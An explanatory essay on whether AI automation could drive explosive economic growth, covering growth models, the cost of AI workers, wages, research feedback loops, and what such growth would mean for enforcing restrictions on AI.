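# Very rapid economic growth from AI automation, and what it would mean for enforcing limits on AI

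## What would count as very rapid growth, and why does it matter for rules on AI?

Some economists and AI researchers use the term "explosive growth" for a rise in world output of at least 30 percent in a single year, about ten times the present rate. Interest in it comes mostly from AI. If AI systems could do most of the work that people do, several ordinary models of economic growth would predict rates of about that size, though other models and most forecasts give much lower ones. The growth rate matters for rules on AI because a restriction (any rule that limits AI's training, spread or use, from a licence to an international pause) means losing the output that the restricted AI would have added. The prospect of gaining that output is also an incentive to break the rule.

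Most of the vocabulary comes from two works. Davidson (2021) assessed the idea for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and judged it plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed about a dozen arguments for and against it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

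### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value that an economy adds in a year by producing goods and services. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Statisticians adjust for inflation, because prices can rise without any increase in production. When they compare countries, they also adjust for differences in living costs. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) gives a series that starts in the year 1 and includes both adjustments.

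The growth rate is the percentage by which this year's output exceeds last year's. Growth compounds because next year's percentage applies to this year's larger total, so small differences in the rate become very large differences in output over time. The doubling time, which is how long output takes to double, makes this easier to see. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate estimates the doubling time in years fairly well at low rates and slightly underestimates it at high rates.

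| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | 33 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

The bottom right-hand figure is a calculation, not a forecast. Readers can take five or ten years of 30 percent growth seriously without believing it could last for 25. Growth in total output also differs from growth in output per head. If output grows by 3 percent and population by 1 percent, the average person's income grows by only about 2 percent.

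### The historical record

For most of history, economic growth was close to zero. *The World Economy*, Angus Maddison's long-run survey for the OECD, estimates that world population rose by a sixth in the first thousand years of the common era, while income per head fell slightly. Between 1000 and 1820, population grew fourfold and income per head by about half, so output grew roughly sixfold in eight centuries. From 1000 to 1998, population grew 22-fold and income per head 13-fold. The first three rows below show the average annual growth in output implied by multiplying population by income per head. The last row comes from Davidson.

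| Period | World output | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | up by less than a sixth | under 0.02% | over 4,000 years |
| 1000 to 1820 | about 6 times | 0.2% | about 320 years |
| 1820 to 1998 | about 48 times | 2.2% | about 32 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | about 2 times | about 3.5% | about 20 years |

The year 1820 falls some way into the Industrial Revolution, so growth before 1700 was if anything a little slower than the second row.

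Davidson describes two ways to read this record. In the series he uses, which his colleague David Roodman compiled, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the rate took over six thousand years and the second took about five hundred. Extrapolating that pattern gives 30 percent within a few decades. But output per head in the United States, the usual stand-in for the technological frontier, has grown at about 1.8 percent a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up, and extrapolating that trend gives about 2 percent a year until 2100. Davidson gives some weight to both readings, but more to the steady one for the near future because its data are better.

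Estimates of GDP before the nineteenth century have improved a great deal. Hardly anyone at the time collected the information needed to estimate GDP, though Our World in Data (2025) names Tuscany in 1427, Holland in 1514 and England in 1086 as places with usable tax records. Maddison's original dataset held 158 observations for the years before 1820. The 2023 edition of the project that continues his work holds close to 2,800, though many are indirect estimates. For the world as a whole, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for a book on the long-term future, lists only the Maddison Project and a paper by the economist J. Bradford DeLong as coming close to best practice.

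*Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (DeLong, 1998) multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. DeLong had no independent income figures for early periods, so in one of his two versions he inferred income from population growth by assuming a constant relationship between them. That version therefore can't serve as evidence that population and income rose together. Joining datasets also adds some error. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* splices together three sources that use different prices, and it rounds all figures before 1990 because of the uncertainty.

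Davidson concedes that the true figures might show roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, followed by one slow step upwards around the Industrial Revolution, rather than a long, smooth acceleration. That would weaken the case for expecting another increase, but anyone arguing against one on this basis would still have to explain why such a step could happen once and not again. No plausible revision removes the gap between world growth before 1700, which was a small fraction of one percent a year, and growth today, which is around 3 percent.

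### What counts as explosive

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, under which output in a given year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in *any* earlier year. The difference matters after a disaster. Suppose a war cuts world output from 100 to 60, and repairs bring it back to 80 the year after. Output has grown by a third, which meets Davidson's threshold, but the world is still poorer than before the war. Under the stricter definition, the year counts only if output passes 130. Erdil and Besiroglu also require that statistical agencies measure output, including new products, at least as well as agencies in rich countries do now, so that an accounting quirk isn't mistaken for explosive growth.

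The definitions also differ in how long the growth must last. Erdil and Besiroglu require only a single year, so a sudden leap followed by a return to 3 percent growth would qualify. When Davidson assigns a probability, he requires output *per head* to grow by more than 30 percent a year for more than ten years. Ten years of that would make the average person about fourteen times richer, while the single leap would make the world about a third richer, so a probability estimated for one definition shouldn't be used for the other.

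The 30 percent threshold is a round number with no theory behind it. It is roughly three times the fastest sustained growth of any large country, since China's economy grew by about 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had. World growth of 10 or 15 percent a year would fall below the threshold but would still be unprecedented.

### How economists describe production

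To ask whether AI could produce such rates, economists need an account of where output comes from. The usual one is a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In the simple version that Erdil and Besiroglu use,

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, and $K$ is capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and other durable things that help to produce. $A$ is total factor productivity: the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, which rises with better technology and organisation. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much labour matters relative to capital, and they take it to be 0.7.

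With that value, doubling the machines and leaving everything else alone raises output by only 23 percent, and multiplying them by ten only doubles it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which helps until nobody is left to use them. Doubling the workers along with the machines exactly doubles output, as it would if one built a copy of every factory and staffed it the same way. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The copied factories need no new inventions, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. If technology doubles as well, output goes up fourfold. So when technology is counted as an input, doubling every input more than doubles output, and the economy has increasing returns to scale.

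Increasing returns speed up growth only if all the important inputs can grow along with output. An input is accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output. Capital is accumulable, since a richer economy builds more machines. Technology is partly accumulable, since a richer economy pays for more research, but that research has so far depended on human researchers. Labour currently isn't accumulable, because people in rich countries don't have more children when their incomes rise. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, describes labour as likely the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. AI systems that could do workers' jobs would make labour accumulable, because firms could buy more of them.

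How completely AI could replace people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each is of little use alone. If AI systems were perfect substitutes for workers, a fixed number of machines could replace each worker. If the elasticity is above one but substitution is imperfect, machines can still replace everybody, but Davidson explains that each further worker takes more capital to replace than the one before. If the elasticity is below one, adding machines without adding workers cannot raise output past a certain level. The formula above has an elasticity of exactly one, the boundary between these two cases. The same reasoning applies to tasks. A task that is essential to production and has not been automated is a weak link, and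 it can hold down output however cheap the other tasks become.

In public argument, it is easy to confuse a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output, with a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, a technology that makes output 10 percent larger once adds about five years of ordinary growth. A technology that raises the growth rate to 3 percent adds less at first, but it catches up after about ten years, and after 25 years the economy is 28 percent larger than it would have been. While a level effect is still under way, it looks the same as a growth effect in the statistics. In one well-known model that Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and keeping growth high requires a constant stream of newly automated tasks.

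### From growth to enforcement

The argument linking rapid growth to rules on AI starts with AI systems coming to do work that people now do. Labour can then be accumulated, so growth rises. Faster growth increases what a company or a country gains by using AI, including in ways that a restriction forbids. Meanwhile, the cost of breaking the restriction falls, because better chips and methods let smaller operations reach a given capability. Erdil and Besiroglu, who make a compact version of this argument, think that holding growth down by regulation would generally take lasting global coordination and possibly control over many scattered actors. They argue that strong incentives and the falling cost of training might make that infeasible.

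The size of the growth effect matters because countries compare themselves with one another. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one abstains from AI and grows at 2 percent a year. If AI lets the other grow at 5 percent, its economy will be a third larger after ten years. If AI lets it grow at 30 percent, its economy will be eleven times as large. A government might accept the smaller gap for the sake of safety, but few seem likely to risk the larger one on trust that other countries will abstain too.

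Each step can fail even if the others hold. AI may take over much office work but stall on tasks that need hands or a human presence. It may replace most labour while growth stays low because a bottleneck limits output. Growth may rise without any single violator gaining much, because competition tends to pass the benefit of a new technology on to customers through lower prices, and a firm that breaks the law can profit only from what it can sell without being detected. The restriction may also forbid little that is profitable. If a rule bars only the largest new training runs and leaves existing systems in use, a violator gains only the difference in value between the forbidden AI and the permitted AI, which could be small even if AI as a whole were very valuable. Breaking the rules may also be difficult. Epoch AI grants that the physical footprint of large training runs may make limits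 on them enforceable, but expects this advantage to shrink as training gets cheaper. How fast it shrinks depends partly on whether detection also improves.

Because the steps are independent, enforcement could also break down without explosive growth. Cheaper computing makes a secret project easier to hide and to pay for whether the economy grows at 3 percent or 30 percent, and people have broken laws for much less than a share of a tenfold boom.

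Erdil and Besiroglu count regulation among the more serious reasons why explosive growth might not happen, so a forecast of explosive growth is partly a forecast that restrictions will be weak or will fail. If a strict international regime held and world growth stayed at 3 percent, that would be poor evidence that there had been little to gain by cheating, because the regime itself could have kept growth low.

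## How could automating work raise the growth rate?

Automation could raise growth even if the pace of invention stayed the same. Once AI can do the work of people, an economy can invest part of its output in more AI workers, which then help produce the output that pays for still more.

### Why adding machines alone doesn't sustain growth

In Erdil and Besiroglu's round figures, the United States in 2019 produced 20 trillion dollars of output with 70 trillion dollars of capital and 180 million workers. If, for illustration, Americans invest a fifth of their output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, they add 4 trillion dollars of new capital and lose 3.5 trillion, so the capital stock grows by 0.7 percent a year.

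If the number of workers and the technology stay constant, growth from adding capital eventually stops. With labour's exponent at 0.7, each further 1 percent of capital adds only 0.3 percent to output, and so to investment, while wear and tear rises by the full 1 percent. Wear and tear catches up with investment once capital reaches four times annual output. Capital is then 21 percent higher than at the start, and output 6 percent higher. If Americans saved 40 percent instead of 20, growth would still stop, but output would by then be 43 percent higher than at the start, which economists call a level effect.

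*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one or less, so scarce labour holds back output however many machines there are. According to the review, rich countries have escaped this limit because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

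Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give a formula for the strength of this brake in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{growth of output per person} = \frac{g}{\alpha}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of total factor productivity and $\alpha$ is labour's exponent, which in a competitive economy is also labour's share of income. If productivity grows at 1.4 percent and labour's share is 0.7, output per person grows at 2 percent. If automation cut labour's share to 0.1, the same productivity growth would give 14 percent, because investment could supply nearly everything that production needs. The formula has an awkward implication, which the paper points out. Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen steadily, and they haven't. Any model that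 predicts a jump from further automation needs to explain why past automation produced none.

### What changes when machines can do the work

If firms can buy machines that do everything a worker does, investment expands the workforce along with the factories, so capital no longer has diminishing returns.

Economists call this the AK model, because output equals a constant $A$ times capital $K$, with AI workers now counted as capital. *The limits to explosive growth*, a critical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces both Davidson's projections and Erdil and Besiroglu's to this model. Growth in the AK model is the saving rate times the output that each dollar of capital yields in a year, minus wear and tear. In the US figures above, annual output is 29 cents per dollar of capital. If that ratio held as capital grew, a saving rate of 20 percent would give growth of just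 under 6 percent before wear and tear. Removing diminishing returns would therefore let growth continue indefinitely without making it explosive. For 30 percent growth at the same saving rate, each dollar of capital would have to yield about 1.50 dollars a year, roughly five times as much as now. Whether it could depends on how much work a dollar spent on AI can buy.

### The digital-worker model

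Erdil and Besiroglu turn that question into a price. They keep the production function $Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 0.7$ and constant technology, but $L$ now counts AI workers as well as people. An AI worker is a system that does as much work as one person, and building one costs $c$ dollars. Society saves a share $s$ of its output, and spends a fraction $f$ of those savings on AI workers and the rest on other capital. The two stocks then change as follows:

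$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{s f Y}{c} - \delta_L L, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = s(1-f)Y - \delta_K K$$

In each equation, the first term is what investment adds and the second is what wears out, at the yearly rates $\delta_L$ and $\delta_K$.

Long-run growth is fastest when $f = \alpha$, so that 70 cents of every invested dollar go to AI workers. Both stocks then grow at the same rate as output. Ignoring wear and tear, that rate is

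$$g_Y = 0.54\,A\,s\,c^{-0.7}$$

where 0.54 comes from the exponents alone ($0.7^{0.7} \times 0.3^{0.3}$). Putting the US output, workforce and capital stock into the production function gives $A \approx 2{,}337$, so growth is about $1{,}262 \times s \times c^{-0.7}$. Setting this to at least 0.3 and solving for the price gives the threshold:

$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7} \text{ dollars}$$

The exponent $10/7$ is $1/0.7$. At a saving rate of 0.2, $s^{10/7}$ is almost exactly 0.1, so growth passes 30 percent if an AI worker costs less than about 15,000 dollars.

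The price can matter so much because the first AI workers would add far more output per dollar than ordinary capital. In 2019, one more American worker added about 78,000 dollars of output a year (0.7 times output per worker). A machine that did the same work for 15,000 dollars would pay for itself in about ten weeks. Spending 15,000 dollars on ordinary capital would add only about 1,300 dollars of output a year. As AI workers multiply, each one adds less, and growth settles towards the long-run rate in the formula. At that point, an economy with 70 trillion dollars of other capital would have about 11 billion AI workers, 60 for each American worker today.

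### How firm is the price of an AI worker?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price from the amount of computing the human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gave a best guess of $10^{15}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$ a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, at roughly 2024 prices, a dollar of AI hardware performs about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP a year. Hardware that matches the brain would therefore cost about 15,000 dollars, which is right at the threshold for a saving rate of 20 percent. They compare that rate with those of Western countries, but East Asian countries have saved much more.

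| Saving rate | Highest price for 30% growth | Growth at 7,500 dollars | Growth at 15,000 dollars | Growth at 150,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,600 dollars | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| 20% | 15,000 dollars | 49% | 30% | 6% |
| 30% | 27,000 dollars | 73% | 45% | 9% |
| 40% | 41,000 dollars | 98% | 60% | 12% |

The figures in the table come from their formula and leave out wear and tear. The last column shows the results if the brain does ten times as much computing, $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, which is at the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates. An AI worker then costs 150,000 dollars, and reaching 30 percent growth would mean investing all output and consuming nothing. At a saving rate of 20 percent, growth would be 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely on that estimate at current prices, so the conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of how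 much computing the brain does.

Hardware has become cheaper since they wrote. They cite evidence that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years. If that trend has held since 2024, an AI worker would now cost about 7,500 dollars, and a saving rate of 12 percent would be enough for 30 percent growth. On the higher brain estimate, an AI worker would cost 75,000 dollars and the required saving rate would be 62 percent, which is still far too high to be realistic. The same trend would bring that price down to 15,000 dollars by about 2032. These figures are extrapolated from an older trend, and heavy demand for AI chips could have kept actual prices higher.

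The result depends heavily on an assumption, made in a footnote, that little capital wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu base their price for computing on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that they expect to run for three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would wear out each year. If other capital wears out at 5 percent a year, the combined loss lowers growth by about 25 percentage points, from 30 percent to 5 percent in their main example. They reply that doubling the saving rate to 40 percent would restore explosive growth, and their formula supports this. Cheaper chips would partly restore it. At a price of 7,500 dollars and a saving rate of 20 percent, growth would be 24 percent after wear and tear.

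Their rounding also helps a little. They assume that an H100 costs 30,000 dollars, can perform $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, which is enough for 1.6 AI workers. The chip alone then costs about 19,000 dollars per worker, which gives growth of 26 percent before wear and tear. Adding the 30,000 dollars they allow for energy over the chip's three years raises the cost to 37,500 dollars per worker and lowers growth to 16 percent.

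The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. The paper gives a price of about 100,000 dollars each for industrial robots, such as those used for spot welding. If a third of AI workers needed a robot body at that price, the average cost would rise to about 48,000 dollars and the required saving rate to 45 percent. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, but nobody knows by how much. The estimate also covers only the cost of running AI workers. Training them may cost far more, but the developer pays for it once and can spread the cost over every copy.

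The price of computing is unlikely to stay constant when so much hardware is needed. In the first year, 4 trillion dollars of American investment would buy 267 million AI workers at 15,000 dollars each. Trammell and Korinek calculate that all the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million, given software as capable and efficient as the brain. Ordering more than 25 times the existing stock would push the price up sharply. But supply is also growing fast. The stock has doubled about every ten months for six years, and if that continued, by the middle of 2029 it could run as many AI workers as the United States has human workers. Building factories and power stations also takes time, although Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce the predicted growth rate only slightly.

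Besiroglu makes the claim more loosely in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, where he suggests that even AI workers costing around 100,000 dollars a year could bring explosive growth if people invested enough of their income. By the paper's formula, they would have to invest about 75 percent, far above the 40 percent that the paper gives for some East Asian countries in the past. In the paper, he and Erdil don't strongly endorse the result because the model simplifies so much. They treat it as evidence that explosive growth is not unlikely, which seems about right. The formula shows convincingly that cheap enough AI workers would bring very fast growth, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular price is low enough. It also assumes that software exists that can do a person's work using as much computation as a human brain.

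### Do other growth models agree?

Trammell and Korinek reach the same broad result without estimating a price. In the simplest case they review, machines are perfect substitutes for people and output is $Y = AK + BL$, where $A$ can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially even if $A$ never changes, and quickly unless $A$ or the saving rate is very low. If $A$ also rises, growth speeds up. Any elasticity of substitution above one has a similar effect in the long run. They conclude that automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if research were not automated.

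Land and other natural resources would slow this down, since investment can't produce more of them. But their owners receive less than 5 percent of income. If machines did all the work, the formula from Aghion and his co-authors would apply with land in place of labour. Productivity growth of 1 percent, divided by a land share of 0.05, would then give output growth of 20 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent when labour is the fixed input.

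An older model produces a similar figure through a different mechanism. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, which should keep growth low. Growth in his model comes from falling computer prices, which he assumed would halve every two years. While computers only assist people, their exponent in the production function is 0.02, and world output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once computers can replace people, they also take over labour's exponent of 0.25. The same fall in prices then affects a much larger part of production, and growth rises to 45 percent a year. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour retains an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

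Hanson thought such rates less absurd because his extrapolation of economic history predicted a comparable speed-up around 2025, though with wide uncertainty. That date has passed, and world growth is still near 3 percent. This counts against the extrapolation but hardly tests the model, since computers still can't do most of the work that people do.

### Why hasn't past automation done this already?

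Automation can produce steady growth if production consists of many tasks that each need the others. Trammell and Korinek explain that when machines take over some of these tasks, workers can concentrate on those that remain. Halving the number of human-only tasks lets people put twice as much effort into each one. This makes labour more productive, much as better technology does, and growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth becomes rapid only when machines can do essentially everything, or when they take over tasks so quickly that labour is no longer scarce.

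Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate both kinds of outcome in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit on what machines can do rises exponentially. Machines can eventually do every human task if there is an upper bound on the computing needed, but otherwise some tasks will always be left for people.

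| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Growth of output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | about 2% | rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | all within 20 years | 18% in the long run | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | all within 5 years | the same long-run rate, sooner | collapse |
| Bout of automation | a large share quickly, but never all | a burst, then back towards 2% | collapse, then recover |

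Two of the growth entries come from the equations rather than a stated figure. Long-run growth under full automation doesn't depend on how long the transition took, so it is the same in both AGI scenarios. After a bout of automation, long-run growth depends only on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

The 18 percent in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* comes from a short formula. Under full automation, each unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out. Subtracting this loss and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume leaves 0.36. Dividing that by 2, a parameter reflecting the household's willingness to postpone consumption, gives 18 percent. This rate is below the threshold for explosive growth, and it depends on very high saving. The same parameters imply that the household invests 56 percent of output. If it invested only 20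 percent, new capital would just replace what wore out and the economy wouldn't grow at all. Erdil and Besiroglu get a higher growth rate with much less saving because, at 15,000 dollars per AI worker, each dollar of their capital yields about three times as much output.

The data don't yet show the change that would raise growth in these models. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour remain complements, that the growth rate isn't rising, and that computing's share of the capital stock hasn't risen sharply. But if the change comes only when machines can do nearly everything, these statistics might give little warning.

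### What would happen to wages?

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in almost all the cases in which automating production brings rapid growth. Wages need not fall, because a smaller share of a much larger output can still be as much money. If labour's share fell from 70 percent to 7 percent while output rose tenfold, workers would earn as much in total as before.

Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation helps workers at first, because plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes people into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers their pay. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent as automation advances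 a little further. From that point, employers pay a worker only what it would cost to use a machine for the same job.

Investment can keep wages from falling if it keeps pace with automation. With the model's parameters and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. After a sudden burst of automation, capital needs time to catch up. In this case, wages eventually rise above the return to capital again, according to Korinek's overview of the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

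Trammell and Korinek are less sure that wages would collapse, even under full automation. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as native workers, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ somewhat, natives gain as a group, and rapid accumulation of machines would raise average wages quickly. But wages can also fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment that makes human workers productive. If land is scarce and robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages go to zero in the long run. They add that it isn't possible to determine from available data how far wages would fall in Korinek and Suh's model, because different assumptions about past technology fit the data equally well.

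Hanson and Besiroglu both point out that people could still grow rich in a world of low wages if they owned the machines. Besiroglu adds that wealthier people already get much more of their income from capital, so inequality could rise sharply. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output. Workers with few assets might therefore support a restriction that owners of capital would pay a great deal to escape.

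### Would more workers make anyone richer?

In the digital-worker model, output grows because the workforce grows. If the human population, factories and farms all doubled, world output might double while the average person was no better off. Fin, the interviewer in the Hear This Idea episode, describes this as an economy growing out without growing up.

AI workers don't consume food or housing, so if output rises fourteenfold in a decade and the human population barely changes, output per person also rises nearly fourteenfold. People would then have to find uses for all the extra output. Without new inventions, they could only have more of what already exists, and at some point another car or another meal is worth very little. Statistics that value goods at market prices would record this falling value as slower growth.

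Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection, and expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI can't speed up research. But they reply that existing technology already supports a very wide range of incomes. Given enough resources, raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new inventions. This is a good answer for roughly the first tenfold increase, since most people could easily use a rich person's income. It is weaker after that, and some of what the rich buy, such as a house on a particular street, can't be multiplied.

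Output could also grow much faster than consumption. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, but producing consumer goods still takes human labour. If the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year and capital's exponent in the production of consumer goods were one third, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year. A government that wanted chips, power stations or weapons would gain much more than households, because output of those could grow by 30 percent a year.

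## Would automating research make growth keep accelerating?

In the digital-worker model, technology never improves, so growth settles at a constant rate. If AI systems also do research, better technology makes the economy larger, which in turn leads to further improvements in technology, so the growth rate could keep rising.

### How ideas drive growth

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as a kind of production whose output is ideas. Any number of factories can use the same idea at once, so one discovery can raise productivity everywhere. This makes a discovery worth more in a large economy than in a small one. But ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

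The economist Charles Jones wrote the search for ideas as an equation in 1995. Much of the recent work on AI research builds on it, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains its parts:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\varphi}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number produces less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\varphi$ were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. When it is positive, that percentage falls as technology advances, and only a growing research effort can keep it from falling.

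The ratio $\lambda/\varphi$, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. The usual estimate for the US economy is 0.32, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that rate, doubling research effort eventually makes the economy only about 25 percent more productive.

Low returns didn't prevent growth from accelerating in the past. Ord cites Michael Kremer (1993), who found that over the last million years growth had been roughly proportional to the size of the world's population. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. That feedback loop ended when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families, but AI systems that do research could restore it.

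### The condition for acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu express this as a condition. Growth keeps accelerating if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varphi} + \beta > 1$$

where $\beta$ is the combined exponent, in the production function, of all the accumulable inputs. Suppose output doubles, and the economy keeps spending the same shares of it on research and on investment. Research effort then doubles, and the resulting technology adds $\lambda/\varphi$ of a doubling to output. The accumulable inputs double as well, and they add $\beta$ of a doubling. If the two contributions add up to more than one, each doubling of output more than pays for the next, and growth speeds up. If they add up to less than one, growth slows unless something outside the loop, such as the human population, is also growing.

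With returns to research of 0.32, $\beta$ has to exceed 0.68. The table uses an exponent of 0.7 for labour and, in the last row, 0.05 for land.

| What investment can expand | $\beta$ | $\lambda/\varphi + \beta$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | 0.30 | 0.62 | slows |
| Machines, buildings and half of labour | 0.65 | 0.97 | slows, but only just |
| Everything except land | 0.95 | 1.27 | keeps accelerating |

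On these figures, growth would start to accelerate once AI could replace a little over half of human labour. That threshold is probably too low, because the production function behind the table has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If the tasks humans still do limit total output, automation would have to be much closer to complete. AI would need to do research as well as ordinary work, because otherwise extra money can't buy much more research effort.

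### Research sectors that help each other

The figure of 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and some kinds of research pay off much better than others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these kinds separately, as a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better AI software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. They call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising, even if it is only accelerating from 2 percent to 3. Steady growth of 40 percent wouldn't qualify, even though it exceeds the 30 percent threshold.

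Automating research strengthens two feedback loops in this model. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in another, which in turn speeds up the first. In the economic loop, research raises output, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

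In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate that combined strength. For every pair of accumulating stocks, such as algorithms and training compute, they use the percentage by which the yearly addition to one rises when the other is 1 percent larger. These percentages form a square table. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the strength of the whole network, is above one.

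An invented example shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose that making software 1 percent better raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8 percent, and that the same is true of chips. On its own, each sector's growth would slow, because its yearly improvement grows more slowly than its technology level. Now suppose that 1 percent better software also raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.3 percent, and that better chips help software by the same amount. When both sectors are 1 percent better, the yearly improvement in each is 1.1 percent larger, so growth in both accelerates. If software helped chips but chips didn't help software, the eigenvalue would still be 0.8, and growth would fade.

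Cunningham and his co-authors break the condition for AI into three channels whose strengths add up. First, better AI directly finds better algorithms. Second, it raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. Third, the extra output pays for compute to run experiments and automated researchers. If AI had no effect on output, only the first channel would remain.

### What drives the six-year result

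Davidson and his three co-authors calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research, together with 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity (a date at which the equations give an infinite value) within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He takes such a date as a sign that some factor missing from the model must come to dominate before then.

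The most important assumption is that software research is already fully automated. It isn't, and the six years leave out however long that takes. The timing also depends on the calibration. If technology in every sector improved half as fast at the start, the same equations would take twice as long to reach the singularity. The trends also come from years in which AI companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have depended on extra compute, which would make the technological loop weaker than it looks.

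According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. That is a substantial assumption, since nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would hold back the rest. The paper's most useful contribution is the general condition, which shows that several loops can accelerate together when none could do so alone. The six-year figure is one illustration of it, and I wouldn't be surprised if equally reasonable inputs gave a much longer or shorter time.

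### How fast could software improve by itself?

New chips need factories that take years to build, but a company can start using better AI software for research almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on software. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

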